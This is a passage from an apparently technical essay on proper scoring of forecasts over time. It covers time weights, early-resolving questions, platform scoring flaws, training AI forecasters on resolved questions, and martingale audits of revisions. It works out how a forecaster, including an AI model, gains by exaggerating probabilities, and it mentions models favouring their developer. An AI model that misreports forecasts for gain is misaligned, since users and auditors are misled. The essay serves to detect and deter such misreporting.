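A language model has a forecast for every day of a question if its developers query it on the day the question opens, don't allow it to decline, and carry each answer forward until the next query. Those forecasts can still be out of date. Querying a model once a week penalises it for six days of news it had no chance to use, so two models' scores are comparable only if the developers queried both on the same schedule.

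### Weights that rise towards the close

Schuler and colleagues argue that even an average with no empty days treats time wrongly. Forecasting usually gets easier as information accumulates, so they think a late mistake should count for more than an early one. Their time-weighted Brier score for one question is

Σ wₜ Bₜ / Σ wₜ,

where Bₜ is the Brier score of the forecast standing on day t, both sums run over all the days the question was open, and the weights wₜ are positive and rise every day. A day without a forecast gets the score of ignorance. If all the weights were equal, this would be the ignorance-filled average from the table above.

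The organiser chooses the weights according to how information is likely to arrive. Schuler and colleagues give four curves for a question that lasts T days:

- **Linear, wₜ = t.** Information arrives at a steady rate, as for a share price at the end of the trading day.
- **Square root, wₜ = √t.** Early information is worth more than later information, as when election officials release the count in batches.
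- **Logistic, wₜ = 1/(1 + e^−(t − T/2)).** Most of the information arrives around the middle, as when a company announces a takeover decision well before the question's scheduled close.
- **Exponential, wₜ = eᵗ.** Almost everything becomes known at the very end, as in a match that a last-minute goal decides.

They tested these scores in a simulation with 200 forecasters and ten yes-or-no questions of 90 days. They assigned each forecaster a fixed level of skill and checked how well the scores recovered it. Forecasts were random, but on average they were better for skilled forecasters, easy questions and later days. Some forecasters strategically delayed their first forecast until the second half of the question, and others started late in the first half for non-strategic reasons. The researchers varied how common each kind of delay was and which of the four curves described the flow of information.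 They ran each of the 16 resulting conditions 1,000 times.

Every score that accounted for timing correlated better with true skill, on average, than the score that skipped empty days. The linear, square-root and logistic versions also gave steadier results than the exponential version or the two equal-weight averages. Matching the weights to the true flow of information made little difference.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that skilled forecasters are less prone to delay. In the main simulation, the correlations were about 0.5 in magnitude, so a score that penalised delay also indirectly measured skill. When Schuler and colleagues set the correlations between forecasters' traits to zero, the linear, square-root and logistic versions no longer had an advantage over any of the equal-weight scores, including the one that skipped empty days.

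They then applied the scores to data from the Good Judgment Project, with 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. They regressed each score on each of the others, where a coefficient near 1 means that two scores rate largely the same forecasters as good. The score that skipped empty days had coefficients between 0.63 and 0.69 with the rest. The scores that filled them had coefficients between 0.94 and 1.00 with one another, and the linear version was statistically indistinguishable from the equal-weight average filled with ignorance. The treatment of empty days therefore changed the assessment of many forecasters, while the choice of weights made very little difference. But these volunteers had no obvious reason to mislead anyone early on, so we can't tell from the data how the weights would affect forecasters who did.

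Schuler and colleagues recommend the linear version as the default, mainly because it favoured superforecasters most. Membership of a superforecaster team had a coefficient of −0.85 with the linear score, compared with −0.78 for the ignorance-filled average and −0.56 for the score that skipped empty days (negative is better). This is weak support because superforecasters had earned their status largely through earlier daily Brier scores, which already rewarded good forecasters for starting early. We would expect another score that rewards early starts to favour them too.

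How a score treats empty days may also explain a disagreement about training and teamwork. Mellers and colleagues found that a short course in probability and working in teams each made forecasts more accurate, even after allowing for when people started and how often they updated. Schuler and colleagues found a small benefit from both on the score that skips empty days, but none on the other scores. They suggest that courses and team discussions take time and so delay forecasts. If so, both findings can be right, because training and teamwork could make forecasts more accurate but leave more days without one.

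### Wrong early and right late, or the reverse

Rising weights favor a forecaster who starts wrong and ends right over one who does the reverse. Suppose a 100-day question resolves as No. One forecaster says 90% for the first 50 days and 10% for the rest, and another says 10% first and 90% afterwards. With equal weights, both have a Brier score of 0.41 (lower is better). With linearly rising weights, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.61. Schuler and colleagues want this result. They argue that if forecasting gets easier over time, someone who was right when it was hard and wrong when it was easy was probably lucky at the start. A skilled forecaster either corrects an early mistake or keeps a forecast that was right.

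One objection is that people often have to decide early, when only the early forecast can help them. Schuler and colleagues reply that early accuracy is useful in the long run only if it comes from skill, because lucky early forecasts will be followed by unlucky ones. They add that managers often reverse a good decision when a later, worse forecast arrives.

This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to find out which forecasters are skilled. It works less well for keeping a forecaster honest, because "wrong early and right late" also describes a forecaster who misleads people for months and then reports honestly before the close. A score that treats early errors leniently does so whether they are honest or deliberate. An organiser can also allow for difficulty without reducing the weight of early days, by averaging Peer scores with equal weights. A Peer score compares forecasters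 who faced the same difficulty on the same day.

### What the weights do to the price of misleading

In the 100-day example, the forecaster believes 30% throughout but reports 60% for the first 90 days. The expected penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, multiplied by the share of the total weight on those days. The table shows this penalty for each set of weights, along with the penalty for a forecaster who exaggerates only on the first 40 days. All penalties are on the scale from 0 to 1.

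| Weights | Share on the last 10 days | Penalty for exaggerating on days 1–90 | Penalty for exaggerating on days 1–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Square root | 15% | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Linear | 19% | 0.073 | 0.015 |
| Logistic | 20% | 0.072 | 0.0000001 |
| Exponential | 99.995% | **0.000004** | practically 0 |

All five rules are strictly proper, because every day has a positive weight. But strict properness doesn't determine the size of the penalty for a dishonest report, and the penalty for 90 days of exaggeration is about 20,000 times smaller with exponential weights than with equal weights. Exponential weights put 63% of the weight on the last day and 95% on the last three, so in practice they produce a final-report score. The logistic curve gives almost no weight to the first 40 days, a weakness that doesn't show up when the forecaster exaggerates for 90 days.

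The exponential and logistic weights also depend on the unit of time. An organiser who scored every hour and kept the formula eᵗ would put 63% of the weight on the last hour. Linear and square-root weights hardly change with the unit.

Linear weights penalise prolonged exaggeration nearly as much as equal weights do, but they do little to deter it in the first weeks. The previous section showed that a forecaster who gains b for each unit of reported probability does best to report p + b/(2w). With b at 0.006 a day and equal weights, someone who believes 30% reports 60% every day. Under linear weights, the same person reports 100% for the first three weeks, 60% around day 50 and 45% on the last day. Linear weights would be a good choice if nobody used the forecast until shortly before the close, but they are considerably worse than equal weights for a user who has to decide in the first month.

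### Setting the weights by when people use the forecasts

An equal-weight average is the expected score of a forecast read at a random moment, as noted in a discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* on the Effective Altruism Forum. But most people don't consult forecasts at random moments. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, suggests that the decisions a forecasting system informs could determine how much its performance in each period matters.

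The insurance example shows why this makes sense. Suppose that many users face the manager's decision at different prices. A user who can insure a dollar for a price of c buys if the forecast is above c. If the true chance is 30% and the forecast says 60%, everyone with a price between 30 and 60 cents buys insurance that isn't worth it, and each loses c − 0.3 per dollar. (The manager paid 40 cents and lost 10.) If the users' prices range evenly from 0 to 1, their average loss is

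∫ (c − p) dc from p to q = (q − p)²/2,

which is half the Brier penalty. So if each day's weight is the share of users who consult the forecast that day, the expected penalty is proportional to the harm that the misreporting does to them.

The best scoring rule depends on the mix of users. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to argue that the right strictly proper rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. The log score, for instance, fits users whose prices cluster near 0 and 1, such as people who insure against rare disasters. We can thus choose a scoring rule that reflects the decisions users face and weights that reflect when they make them.

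Weights based on use also deter misleading reports on the days when a forecaster has the most to gain from them. A forecaster who wants to sell insurance probably gains more from an exaggeration when 1,000 people read it than when ten do. If b and w both grow in proportion to the number of readers, b/(2w) is the same every day, and the forecaster has no reason to save the largest exaggerations for the busiest days. Under equal weights, the exaggerations would be largest on those days. In the case of the manager who decides on day 40, a false report of 100% on that day alone worsened the score by only 0.005 under equal weights. If day 40 had half the total weight, it would worsen the score by 0.245.

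The organisers have to fix such weights before the question opens, based on expected rather than actual use. People may look at a forecast more often when the event is becoming likely, in which case weights based on actual use would be correlated with the outcome. If a day gets twice the weight when the answer is Yes, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%. Schuler and colleagues mention estimating the weights afterwards from the number of newspaper reports, but they advise against it because forecasters need to know their incentives in advance. A company that runs an AI forecaster could avoid the problem by estimating the weights from its records of when people consulted the forecaster on earlier questions of the same type.

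A weighted average of scores doesn't measure how each forecast relates to the ones before it, whatever the weights. Regnier gives an example of two forecasting systems that have identical scores in each period, and so identical averages under any weights, even though one system's forecasts could be improved just by using its own earlier ones.

### A false start followed by honest updating

The calculations so far treat each day's report as a separate choice. A forecaster could also lie once at the start and then update correctly from that lie as evidence comes in, so that it affects every later report. *Forward-looking scoring rules* (Pruss, 2026) proves that adopting a false starting belief in this way can't improve a person's expected score over a lifetime, provided that they would otherwise update their true beliefs by conditional probability.

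Pruss starts with a proper score and a person who will later learn which of several possibilities is true. He scores the person's present beliefs by the score they will have after being updated on this evidence. To show that this forward-looking score is also proper, he compares two plans. The first is to keep one's present beliefs and update them on the evidence, and the second is to switch to other beliefs now and update those. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that no plan for responding to evidence has a higher expected score than updating one's actual beliefs by conditional probability. The second plan is one such response to the same evidence, so it can't do better than the first, which is what it means for the forward-looking score to be proper.

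A lifetime score is the sum of the scores at every moment. A sum of proper scores is proper. The first term is the original score, taken before any evidence arrives, so if the original score is strictly proper, the whole sum is too. The same holds if the scores are multiplied by any fixed positive weights.

An example shows why the first term is needed. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, and an inspection halfway through the question will produce a warning with an 80% chance if the event is going to happen and a 20% chance if it isn't. An honest forecaster moves to 63% after a warning and to 10% after a clean result. One who falsely reports 60% at the start and updates correctly from there moves to 86% or 27%. The false start adds an expected penalty of 0.09 before the inspection and still adds 0.039 after it, for an average of 0.064 over the question's lifetime.

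Now suppose the forecaster lies only about how likely the warning is, putting it at 60% when they believe 38%. Their first forecast is then 42%, but after the inspection they report 63% or 10%, as an honest forecaster would. A lifetime score includes the first half of the question, so it penalizes this lie, though only by 0.007 on average. A score that started after the inspection would not penalize it at all.

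The theorem applies to forecasters who care only about their score, so it doesn't rule out exaggeration by someone who stands to gain from it in another way. It also assumes a lifetime of known length, but Pruss's follow-up, *Epistemic utilities and death* (2026), extends it to lifetimes that end at random.

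## Questions that can resolve early

The question "Will the prime minister leave office before June?" can resolve as Yes on any day, but as No only at the end of May. It is an early-resolving question, meaning that one outcome can settle it before the scheduled close. Questions about wars, resignations, mergers and technical breakthroughs often have this form. Anyone who averages a score over time must decide how to treat the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close. Leaving them out rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance of the event.

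### A two-period example

Suppose a question covers two periods of equal length. The event has a 20% chance of happening in period 1, a 20% chance of happening in period 2 and a 60% chance of not happening. The honest forecast at the start is 40%. If nothing happens in period 1, the honest forecast falls to 25%, because the event happens in 20 of the remaining 80 cases.

Now suppose the organisers average the Brier score only until the question resolves. If the event happens in period 1, the first forecast, q, is the only one and gets all the weight. Otherwise it gets half. The part of the expected score that depends on q is

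0.2(1 − q)² + ½ × 0.2(1 − q)² + ½ × 0.6q² = 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

This is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 50%. A forecaster who honestly reports 40% expects 0.156 from this part of the score, while one who reports 50% expects 0.150. The table compares this average with two other scores.

| Score | Weight on first forecast if event in period 1 | If event in period 2 | If no event | Best first forecast |
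|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average until resolution | 1 | ½ | ½ | **50%** |
| Average over scheduled lifetime | ½ | ½ | ½ | 40% |
| Final-report | 1 | 0 | 0 | **100%** |

The average until resolution doesn't reward honest forecasts because the weight on the first forecast depends on the outcome. That weight averages 0.75 when the answer is Yes and 0.5 when it is No. Switching to the log score wouldn't help. With these weights, under any strictly proper rule, someone who believes 40% gets the best expected score by starting with a forecast of 50%.

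A final-report score only ignores early forecasts when the resolution date is fixed, but it rewards false ones when a question can resolve early. A forecast made before the last day then counts only if the event happens before the forecaster can replace it, and in that case the answer is Yes. The best strategy is therefore to announce 100% every day until the last one and then report honestly.

If the organisers fix the weights in advance at half for each period, the best first forecast is 40% again. If the event has already happened by period 2, they can give any constant score for that period, since no forecast affects it.

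### The fault on forecasting platforms

In 2021, several public forecasting sites averaged a forecaster's Brier scores only until the question resolved. Sempere and Lawsen found this rule on Good Judgment Open, and on CSET-Foretell and other sites that ran on Cultivate Labs software. These sites multiplied the average score by the share of the question's lifetime in which the forecaster had a forecast standing, and they counted that lifetime only up to the actual resolution. If a 100-day question resolved after ten days, someone who had forecast from the start got credit for 100% participation rather than 10%.

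Sempere and Lawsen prove that this score isn't proper with an example. An event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. Let t be the chance of the event and s the first stretch's share of the scheduled lifetime. If the forecaster reports q during that stretch and 0% afterwards, the expected Brier score is

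t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)sq²,

which is lowest at

q = t/(t + (1 − t)s).

With t = 0.1 and s = 2/52, the best report is 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% expects a score of 0.081 from reporting 10% and 0.026 from reporting 74%. Good Judgment Open also subtracted the crowd's score from each forecaster's, but this doesn't change the best report, because a forecaster can't control the crowd's score.

Sempere and Lawsen give the general formula as t/(t + i), which is correct if i stands for (1 − t)s. But when they apply it to an event that has a 1% chance of happening and can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, they mistakenly put the best report at 99.86% instead of about 88%. Their broader point still holds, because the best report approaches 100% as the first stretch becomes a smaller part of the lifetime. They note that the fault would have fully affected a question asked at the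 start of the Cuban missile crisis about a nuclear exchange within two years.

Sempere and Lawsen illustrate the fault with the crowd's forecast on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand by 23 April 2021. It started high, although he had been in office for 2,346 days. That fits the incentive, but it is one question, and the crowd may simply have overestimated the chance that he would lose office. Sempere and Lawsen don't think forecasters exaggerated on purpose. They suggest that people may have learned to forecast this way from their scores, or that those who happened to do so rose in the rankings.

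The company behind Good Judgment Open said it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised the issue with IARPA during the 2011–2015 tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. The daily averages in the previous section come from that tournament, so they have the same fault. The company added that the in-house platform for its superforecasters used a proper score.

The fault may also have made "extremizing", the Good Judgment Project's method of pushing its crowd forecasts towards 0% or 100%, look more effective than it was. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening during the first half of a question and no chance afterwards. Raising the first forecast from 60% to 75% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150 under the faulty rule, but worsens it from 0.24 to 0.2625 under a plain Brier score. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the overall effect was small.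 The project also beat its rivals by much more than an advantage of this size could explain.

A platform may change its rules at any time, so a forecaster should check how it treats the days after an early resolution. If it drops those days from the average, the score has this fault.

### Score truncation

Metaculus said in 2016 that its switch to time-averaged scores also fixed a concern about early resolutions. Under its present rules, Metaculus averages over every moment from the opening to the scheduled close and gives a score of 0 for the time after an early resolution. It calls this score truncation. (Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same remedy under the confusing name of *not* truncating the participation rate.)

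Metaculus explains the truncation rule with the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Without the rule, a forecaster could start close to 100%, since only a landing can settle the question early, and lower the forecast as 2030 approaches. Truncation in effect makes each day a separate question, with a weight the platform has fixed in advance.

The drawback is that forecasters can be right and still get a small score. Suppose a 100-day question resolves as Yes after ten days. Someone who forecast 90% throughout has a Baseline score of +85 on each of those ten days and 0 on the other 90, for an average of +8.5. If the event had happened on the last day, the same forecast would have scored +85. Losses shrink too. A constant forecast of 10% scores -23 if the question resolves after ten days and -232 if it resolves on the last day. Sempere and Lawsen report that new users complained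 about this often enough for Metaculus to add an explanation to its FAQ.

Because these scores are small, the events that came soonest, and perhaps surprised people most, count least when someone ranks forecasters by their total. Letting the last forecast run on to the scheduled close would give these events more weight, but it would also bring the fault back. In the two-period example, the first forecast would again get full weight if the event happened in period 1 and half the weight otherwise.

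They can safely change the constant. If Metaculus gave everyone +100 for each day after an early resolution, the 90% forecaster would average +98.5 and the 10% forecaster about +67. The gap would still be 32 points, so the incentive to report honestly would be the same. But if forecasters can bring the event about, a generous constant would reward them for doing so early. A plain Brier score of 0 for the remaining days has the same effect, because 0 is a perfect score.

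Pruss raised a similar problem about human lives when he warned that his theorem about lifetime scores might fail because people don't know when they will die. A random ending need not cause trouble, though, because Pruss adds up the scores from every moment, so an early moment counts equally in a short life and a long one. In the two-period example, adding up the scores likewise makes 40% the best first forecast. The problem arises only when someone divides the total by how long the question actually lasted. A forecaster must also treat a question still being open as evidence, as in the fall from 40% to 25% after an uneventful first period.

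Philosophers disagree about how far a scoring rule can weight errors more heavily in some outcomes than in others. In *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, Janda (2023) responds to Levinstein's claim that no strictly proper rule of a certain broad kind allows this, arguing that an accuracy-based theory of belief can accommodate it. An organiser who fixes the weights in advance doesn't need to settle this.

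### Forecasters who prefer early rewards

Fixed weights are not enough if the forecaster cares more about rewards that come sooner. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, commenting on a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would bring many points, but a No was years away and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

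Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out what such a forecaster should report. In their example, Alice has won the first match of a best-of-three series against Bob, and the question is whether she will win the series. She can win it in match 2 or match 3, but she can lose it only in match 3. The organiser pays the forecaster, according to a strictly proper score, as soon as the series ends. The forecaster values a payment after match 2 at 1 + r times the same payment after match 3. If p is the forecaster's belief that Alice will win the series and a is the chance that she wins it in match 2, the best report is

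(p + ar)/(1 + ar).

With p = 40% and a = 20%, a forecaster with r = 1 does best to report 50%. This matches the two-period example because an early Yes counts double in both cases. With r = 0.1, the best report is 41%. If the organiser asks whether Bob will win, the distortion goes the other way, and the forecaster with r = 1 reports 50% when they believe 60%. When a question can resolve early in either direction, such as whether a named person will be a company's next chief executive, the direction of the distortion depends on which early outcome the forecaster thinks more likely.

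The same problem affects forecasts of when an event will happen, which give, for every date, the chance that it will have happened by then. A common score for these forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), adds up the Brier scores for all the dates. Hoga and Lehmann prove that a forecaster who discounts later payments and gets paid when the event happens should shift probability towards earlier dates. Suppose an event is equally likely at any moment in the coming year, and the forecaster values a payment a year from now at 37% of an immediate one. An honest forecaster would report a 50% chance that the event happens in the first half of the year, but reporting 62% maximizes the expected discounted payment. An extremely impatient forecaster would put all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

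### Evidence from Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this pattern in all 2,005 yes-or-no events on Metaculus in August 2024, leaving out those whose outcome might not have been known by then. They classified 775 as having a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could happen early but not fail early, such as whether Ukraine would sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. They then compared each of 202 active forecasters' calibration on the first kind of event with the same person's calibration on the second, and reweighted the events by topic, so the result shouldn't simply reflect different people or subjects.

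Forecasts for the fixed-date events were close to calibrated, while those for the early-resolving events were too high. Among events forecast at 25%, 23.2% of the fixed-date ones and 17.1% of the early-resolving ones happened. In a straight-line fit by the researchers, early-resolving events that happened 70% of the time had an average forecast of 79%, compared with 70% for fixed-date events that happened equally often. The line is only a rough guide at the top of the scale, where it implies an average forecast above 100% for events that happened 90% of the time.

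Score truncation was in force for most of the period, so the fault that Sempere and Lawsen found can't easily explain the gap. But a cognitive bias may also lead people to overestimate dramatic events, which are often ones that can happen early. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't separate such a bias from a preference for early rewards in their main data. To argue against the bias explanation, they use another 197 events, mostly in sport, that could fail early but not happen early, such as Germany winning the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts for these events tended to be too low, as their theory predicts, though the pattern was less clear. They consider it implausible that a cognitive bias would make people overestimate events that can happen early but underestimate events that can fail early.

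This argument works against a bias towards saying Yes, but less well against a bias towards expecting something to happen soon. Someone with that second bias would overestimate both the chance that a prime minister resigns and the chance that Germany gets knocked out, which produces the same reversal.

The size of the effect is also some reason to doubt that impatience alone explains it. Under the formula, impatience alone turns a belief of 70% into a report of 79% only if ar is about 0.43. Since a can't exceed 0.7, r would have to be at least 0.6, meaning that forecasters value an early reward at least 60% more than one at the close. The median forecast in the study had a horizon of only 118 days. Such strong impatience over that time seems unlikely for money, though perhaps less so for points on a website that people may stop visiting.

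One result fits Hoga and Lehmann's explanation better. At a frequency of 70%, their coefficients imply a gap between the two kinds of event of about 8 points when they keep only each person's first forecast on an event, and about 6 points when they keep only the last. Impatience should matter more when the wait is longer, although a bias might also fade as evidence comes in. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that the data understate what fully self-interested forecasters would do, since many people dislike misreporting even when it benefits them. They call for a controlled experiment, which could measure r directly. Until then, the study is good evidence that forecasts on early-resolving questions run high, but weaker evidence that impatience is the cause.

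### What an organiser can do about impatience

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies and prefer the simplest, which is to reward everyone on a date fixed in advance. The organiser asks "Will China have invaded Taiwan by 1 January?" and gives no reward before 1 January, even if the invasion happens the previous March. A forecaster who discounts the future then discounts the rewards for both outcomes equally. But the date can't be so distant that forecasters stop caring about the reward, and an organiser can't delay every kind of reward, such as the admiration a commentator would win in March for having predicted the invasion.

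The organiser could instead pay more for later resolutions, to make up for the discounting. In the example with r = 1, a payment after match 3 would have to be twice as large as one after match 2. The organiser would need to know each forecaster's discount rate, and the scores would be harder to understand.

Removing rewards could also remove the distortion, but it would take away a reason to be accurate. It might not work, because most forecasts in the Metaculus study earned only reputation. Users could also correct published forecasts for the average exaggeration, for example by reading 79% as 70%. But they would need to know how much each forecaster exaggerates, and a forecaster who expected the correction could exaggerate further to offset it.

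### Models trained on questions that have already resolved

Impatience can distort people's forecasts, but it need not affect a language model in training. If developers replay old events and compute every reward at once, the model is rewarded just as quickly for questions that resolve No late as for those that resolve Yes early. Developers can still create the same distortion through their choice of training questions.

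Suppose the developers have 100 questions that opened two periods ago and 100 that opened one period ago, all with the probabilities of the two-period example. The older questions have all resolved, 40 as Yes and 60 as No. Of the newer questions, 20 have resolved as Yes and 80 are still open. If the developers train on every resolved question, they have 60 Yes answers among 120 questions. A model trained on these with a proper score will forecast 50% when such questions open, although the true chance is 40%. Leaving out the open questions has the same effect as using a forecaster who doesn't care about later rewards.

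The remedy is to select questions by their scheduled close rather than by whether they have resolved. The developers would use only the older group until the newer one reached its close. Training on short questions is not a problem in itself, as long as the set includes every question whose scheduled close has passed.

Training can also introduce discounting. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, which makes a reward count slightly less for each step before it arrives. Suppose a model updates its forecast daily in a simulated 100-day question and gets its reward at resolution, with a discount factor of 0.99 per day. A reward on day 10 then counts about 2.5 times as much as one on day 100. If the event has a 20% chance of happening on day 10 and a 20% chance on day 100, the model maximizes its expected discounted reward by starting at 54% instead of the correct 40%. The developers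 can avoid this by setting the factor to 1 or by always giving the reward on day 100.

A model might also come to optimize mainly for near-term rewards, and Arun's proposal is meant for such models. If a question could resolve Yes this month but could not resolve No until next year, a model that optimized only for this month's rewards would do best to report 100%.

### Scoring questions that are still open

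Waiting for every question's scheduled close takes time, so developers may want to use what they already know about open questions. If an event hasn't happened after a month, they know it will take longer than a month or never happen. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows how to score forecasts properly with these observations when everyone faces the same cut-off.

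Their method requires a forecast of when the event will happen, and not just whether it will. Let F(s) be the forecast chance that the event has happened by time s, and let o(s) be 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. With a cut-off at time τ, the score is

∫ (F(s) − o(s))² ds from 0 to τ.

This is the CRPS restricted to times before the cut-off. At time τ, the organiser knows every value of o(s) in the formula, whether or not the event has happened. In the two-period example, an honest forecaster gives a 20% chance that the event happens by the end of period 1 and a 40% chance by the end of period 2. After period 1, the organiser can score the 20% on every question, including those still open, and leave the 40% until later.

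Taggart and colleagues use a simulation of 10,000 products that eventually fail to show that leaving out open cases can favor biased forecasts. Two forecasters have the same information, but one reports honestly and the other predicts failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If only those are scored, the biased forecaster gets a CRPS of 0.237 and the honest one gets 0.315 (lower is better). The restricted CRPS with a six-month cut-off covers all the products, and the honest forecaster then scores better, with 0.232 against 0.275.

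They find the same error in the survival-CRPS, a score from medical statistics. This score counts times beyond the cut-off if the event has happened, but stops at the cut-off if it hasn't. As with the average until resolution, the outcome determines how much of the forecast counts, so the pessimist again gets the better score.

Open cases can make up most of the data. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology applied the method to two systems that forecast when a river will first flood within the next seven days. The systems issued forecasts 665 times, and in more than 81% of those cases the river didn't reach even the minor flood level that week. The restricted CRPS includes these cases, and by that score one system was significantly better than the other.

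The method doesn't test forecasts beyond the cut-off. At six months in the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who predicted failures too late beat an honest but less informed one, by 0.380 to 0.440. At twelve months the honest one was ahead, by 0.920 to 0.943. A developer who chose between them at six months would get the worse forecaster for the full year. The cut-off also rules out some kinds of forecast. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score can properly reward a forecast of the average time until an event, because moving probability between dates beyond the cut-off can change the average without affecting anything the organiser has observed. The organiser can still score a forecast of the median, or of the date by which the event has a 90% chance of having happened.

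Their results also assume a cut-off fixed in advance, so they don't cover cases that drop out of observation at random times, as patients often do in medical studies. An organiser who stops following a question once the event looks unlikely would need other methods.

An organiser can also use a series of cut-offs to deal with impatience. Hoga and Lehmann note that one could replace a question about timing with a separate question for each date, though they consider continuous scoring difficult in practice. It should be easier with an AI forecaster, which can supply a full timeline whenever someone asks. The organiser would score the forecast for each date only on that date, even if the event had already happened. An impatient forecaster would then care less about the later dates, but would have no reason to misreport the chance for any of them.

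## Checking a forecaster's revisions before the outcome is known

Every score described so far can be computed only after the outcome is known, or at least after the first of several cut-off dates. An auditor with enough of a forecaster's revisions can start earlier by testing whether successive forecasts of the same event are consistent with each other in the way that honest, rational forecasts must be.

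### Why honest revisions are unpredictable

Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, use the example of someone who forecasts every Monday, and again every Tuesday, whether it will rain that Friday. Suppose she always says 80% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday. Her Monday forecasts are calibrated only if it rains on 80% of Fridays, and her Tuesday forecasts only if it rains on 20% of them. Both can't be true, so we know before any Friday arrives that she is miscalibrated. If it rains on a share r of Fridays, the average penalty for the two forecasts is ½(0.8 − r)² + ½(0.2 − r)², which is at least 0.09 whatever r is.

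Suppose a forecaster says 50% every Monday, then watches a weather report and revises her forecast to 60% in half of the weeks and 40% in the other half. Her forecasts can be calibrated both before and after the report, because 60% and 40% average to 50%. If she said 55% every Monday and still revised to 60% and 40% equally often, the two sets of forecasts couldn't both be calibrated.

An honest forecast is an average over everything the forecaster might learn next, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. If she expects to have a higher forecast tomorrow, she already has a reason to raise it today. In symbols,

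E[pₜ₊₁ | p₁, …, pₜ] = pₜ,

which is the martingale property.

The rule holds only on average, so honest forecasts can still fall steadily on one question. In the two-period example from the previous section, the honest forecast falls from 40% to 25% in 80% of cases and jumps to 100% in the rest, so the average revision is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 15 = 0 points. But an auditor who looked only at questions still open after period 1 would see that every forecast had fallen 15 points, and might wrongly accuse the forecaster of exaggerating. To avoid this, the auditor should choose questions by when they opened and count an early resolution as a final revision to 0% or 100%.

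A forecaster who fails one of these checks is making an error, but it may not be deliberate. Someone who honestly overestimates every risk will tend to revise their forecasts downward, just like someone who exaggerates risks to sell insurance.

### The average revision

The simplest check is to average the revisions over a fixed period, such as a question's first 30 days, across many questions. The average should be close to zero. If the forecaster in the 100-day example reports 60% while believing 30% on every question, the average revision when they go back to reporting their true beliefs is −30 points.

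Smaller exaggerations take more questions to detect. If revisions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 100 independent questions has a standard error of 2 points, so an exaggeration of 5 points would probably be detectable. A hundred questions about the same election would be much less informative, because one piece of news can change all the forecasts.

The auditor also has to decide which direction of revision to count as positive. If a forecaster overstates the chance of a merger on one question and understates the chance of a lawsuit on another, the later revisions may cancel out and average zero. An auditor who suspects a particular motive should count revisions as positive when they move towards the answer the forecaster would like people to believe. If a model might favour its developer, as the Claude models did in Betley and colleagues' experiment, the auditor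 should sort the questions by which answer would be good news for the developer.

The check works less well before resolution if the forecaster starts with a lie and then updates correctly from it. In the earlier inspection example, a forecaster who believes 30% but first reports 60% has an average forecast of 49% after the inspection, so only about a third of the exaggeration has disappeared. The rest shows up when the question resolves. A forecaster who keeps reporting 60% until the end gives the auditor no revisions to check.

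### Correlation between revisions

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a further check in 1987. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) describes his result that revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with each other if each forecast uses all the information in the earlier ones. Nordhaus was interested in forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, but the result also holds for probabilities.

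An auditor can multiply each revision by the one before it and average the products. Nordhaus was concerned about forecasters who smooth their forecasts because they don't like to make large changes at once. Suppose news raises a forecaster's belief from 30% to 70%, but their published forecast moves only half the remaining distance each day, to 50%, 60% and then 65%. Every revision is upward, so the products are positive. Negative products suggest that the forecaster overreacts and then corrects.

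This check can also catch a forecaster who hides an exaggeration by lowering the forecast three points a day over the last ten days. Honest forecasts on questions with a deadline also fall in small steps, but sometimes the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. The product of that jump and the small fall before it is a large negative number, which balances the many small positive products over a full set of questions.

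Standard correlation tests are unreliable here because revisions tend to get smaller as forecasts approach 0% or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, ran one such test on simulated forecasts from perfectly rational forecasters. It should have rejected 5% of the datasets but rejected 67%. Regression with standard errors that allow for unequal variances mostly solves the problem. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, suggest regressing revisions on earlier forecasts. All the coefficients should be zero.

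The result also depends on how often the auditor checks the forecast. If a forecaster overreacts on Monday and corrects the error on Thursday, successive revisions are negatively correlated when measured every three days, but perhaps not when measured daily.

### Movement and uncertainty

A forecaster who keeps revising a forecast should, on average, be getting more certain. Augenblick and Rabin test this by comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of squared revisions. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It is also the expected Brier score of an honest forecast. For honest forecasts, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

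To see why, let p be today's forecast and p′ tomorrow's. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

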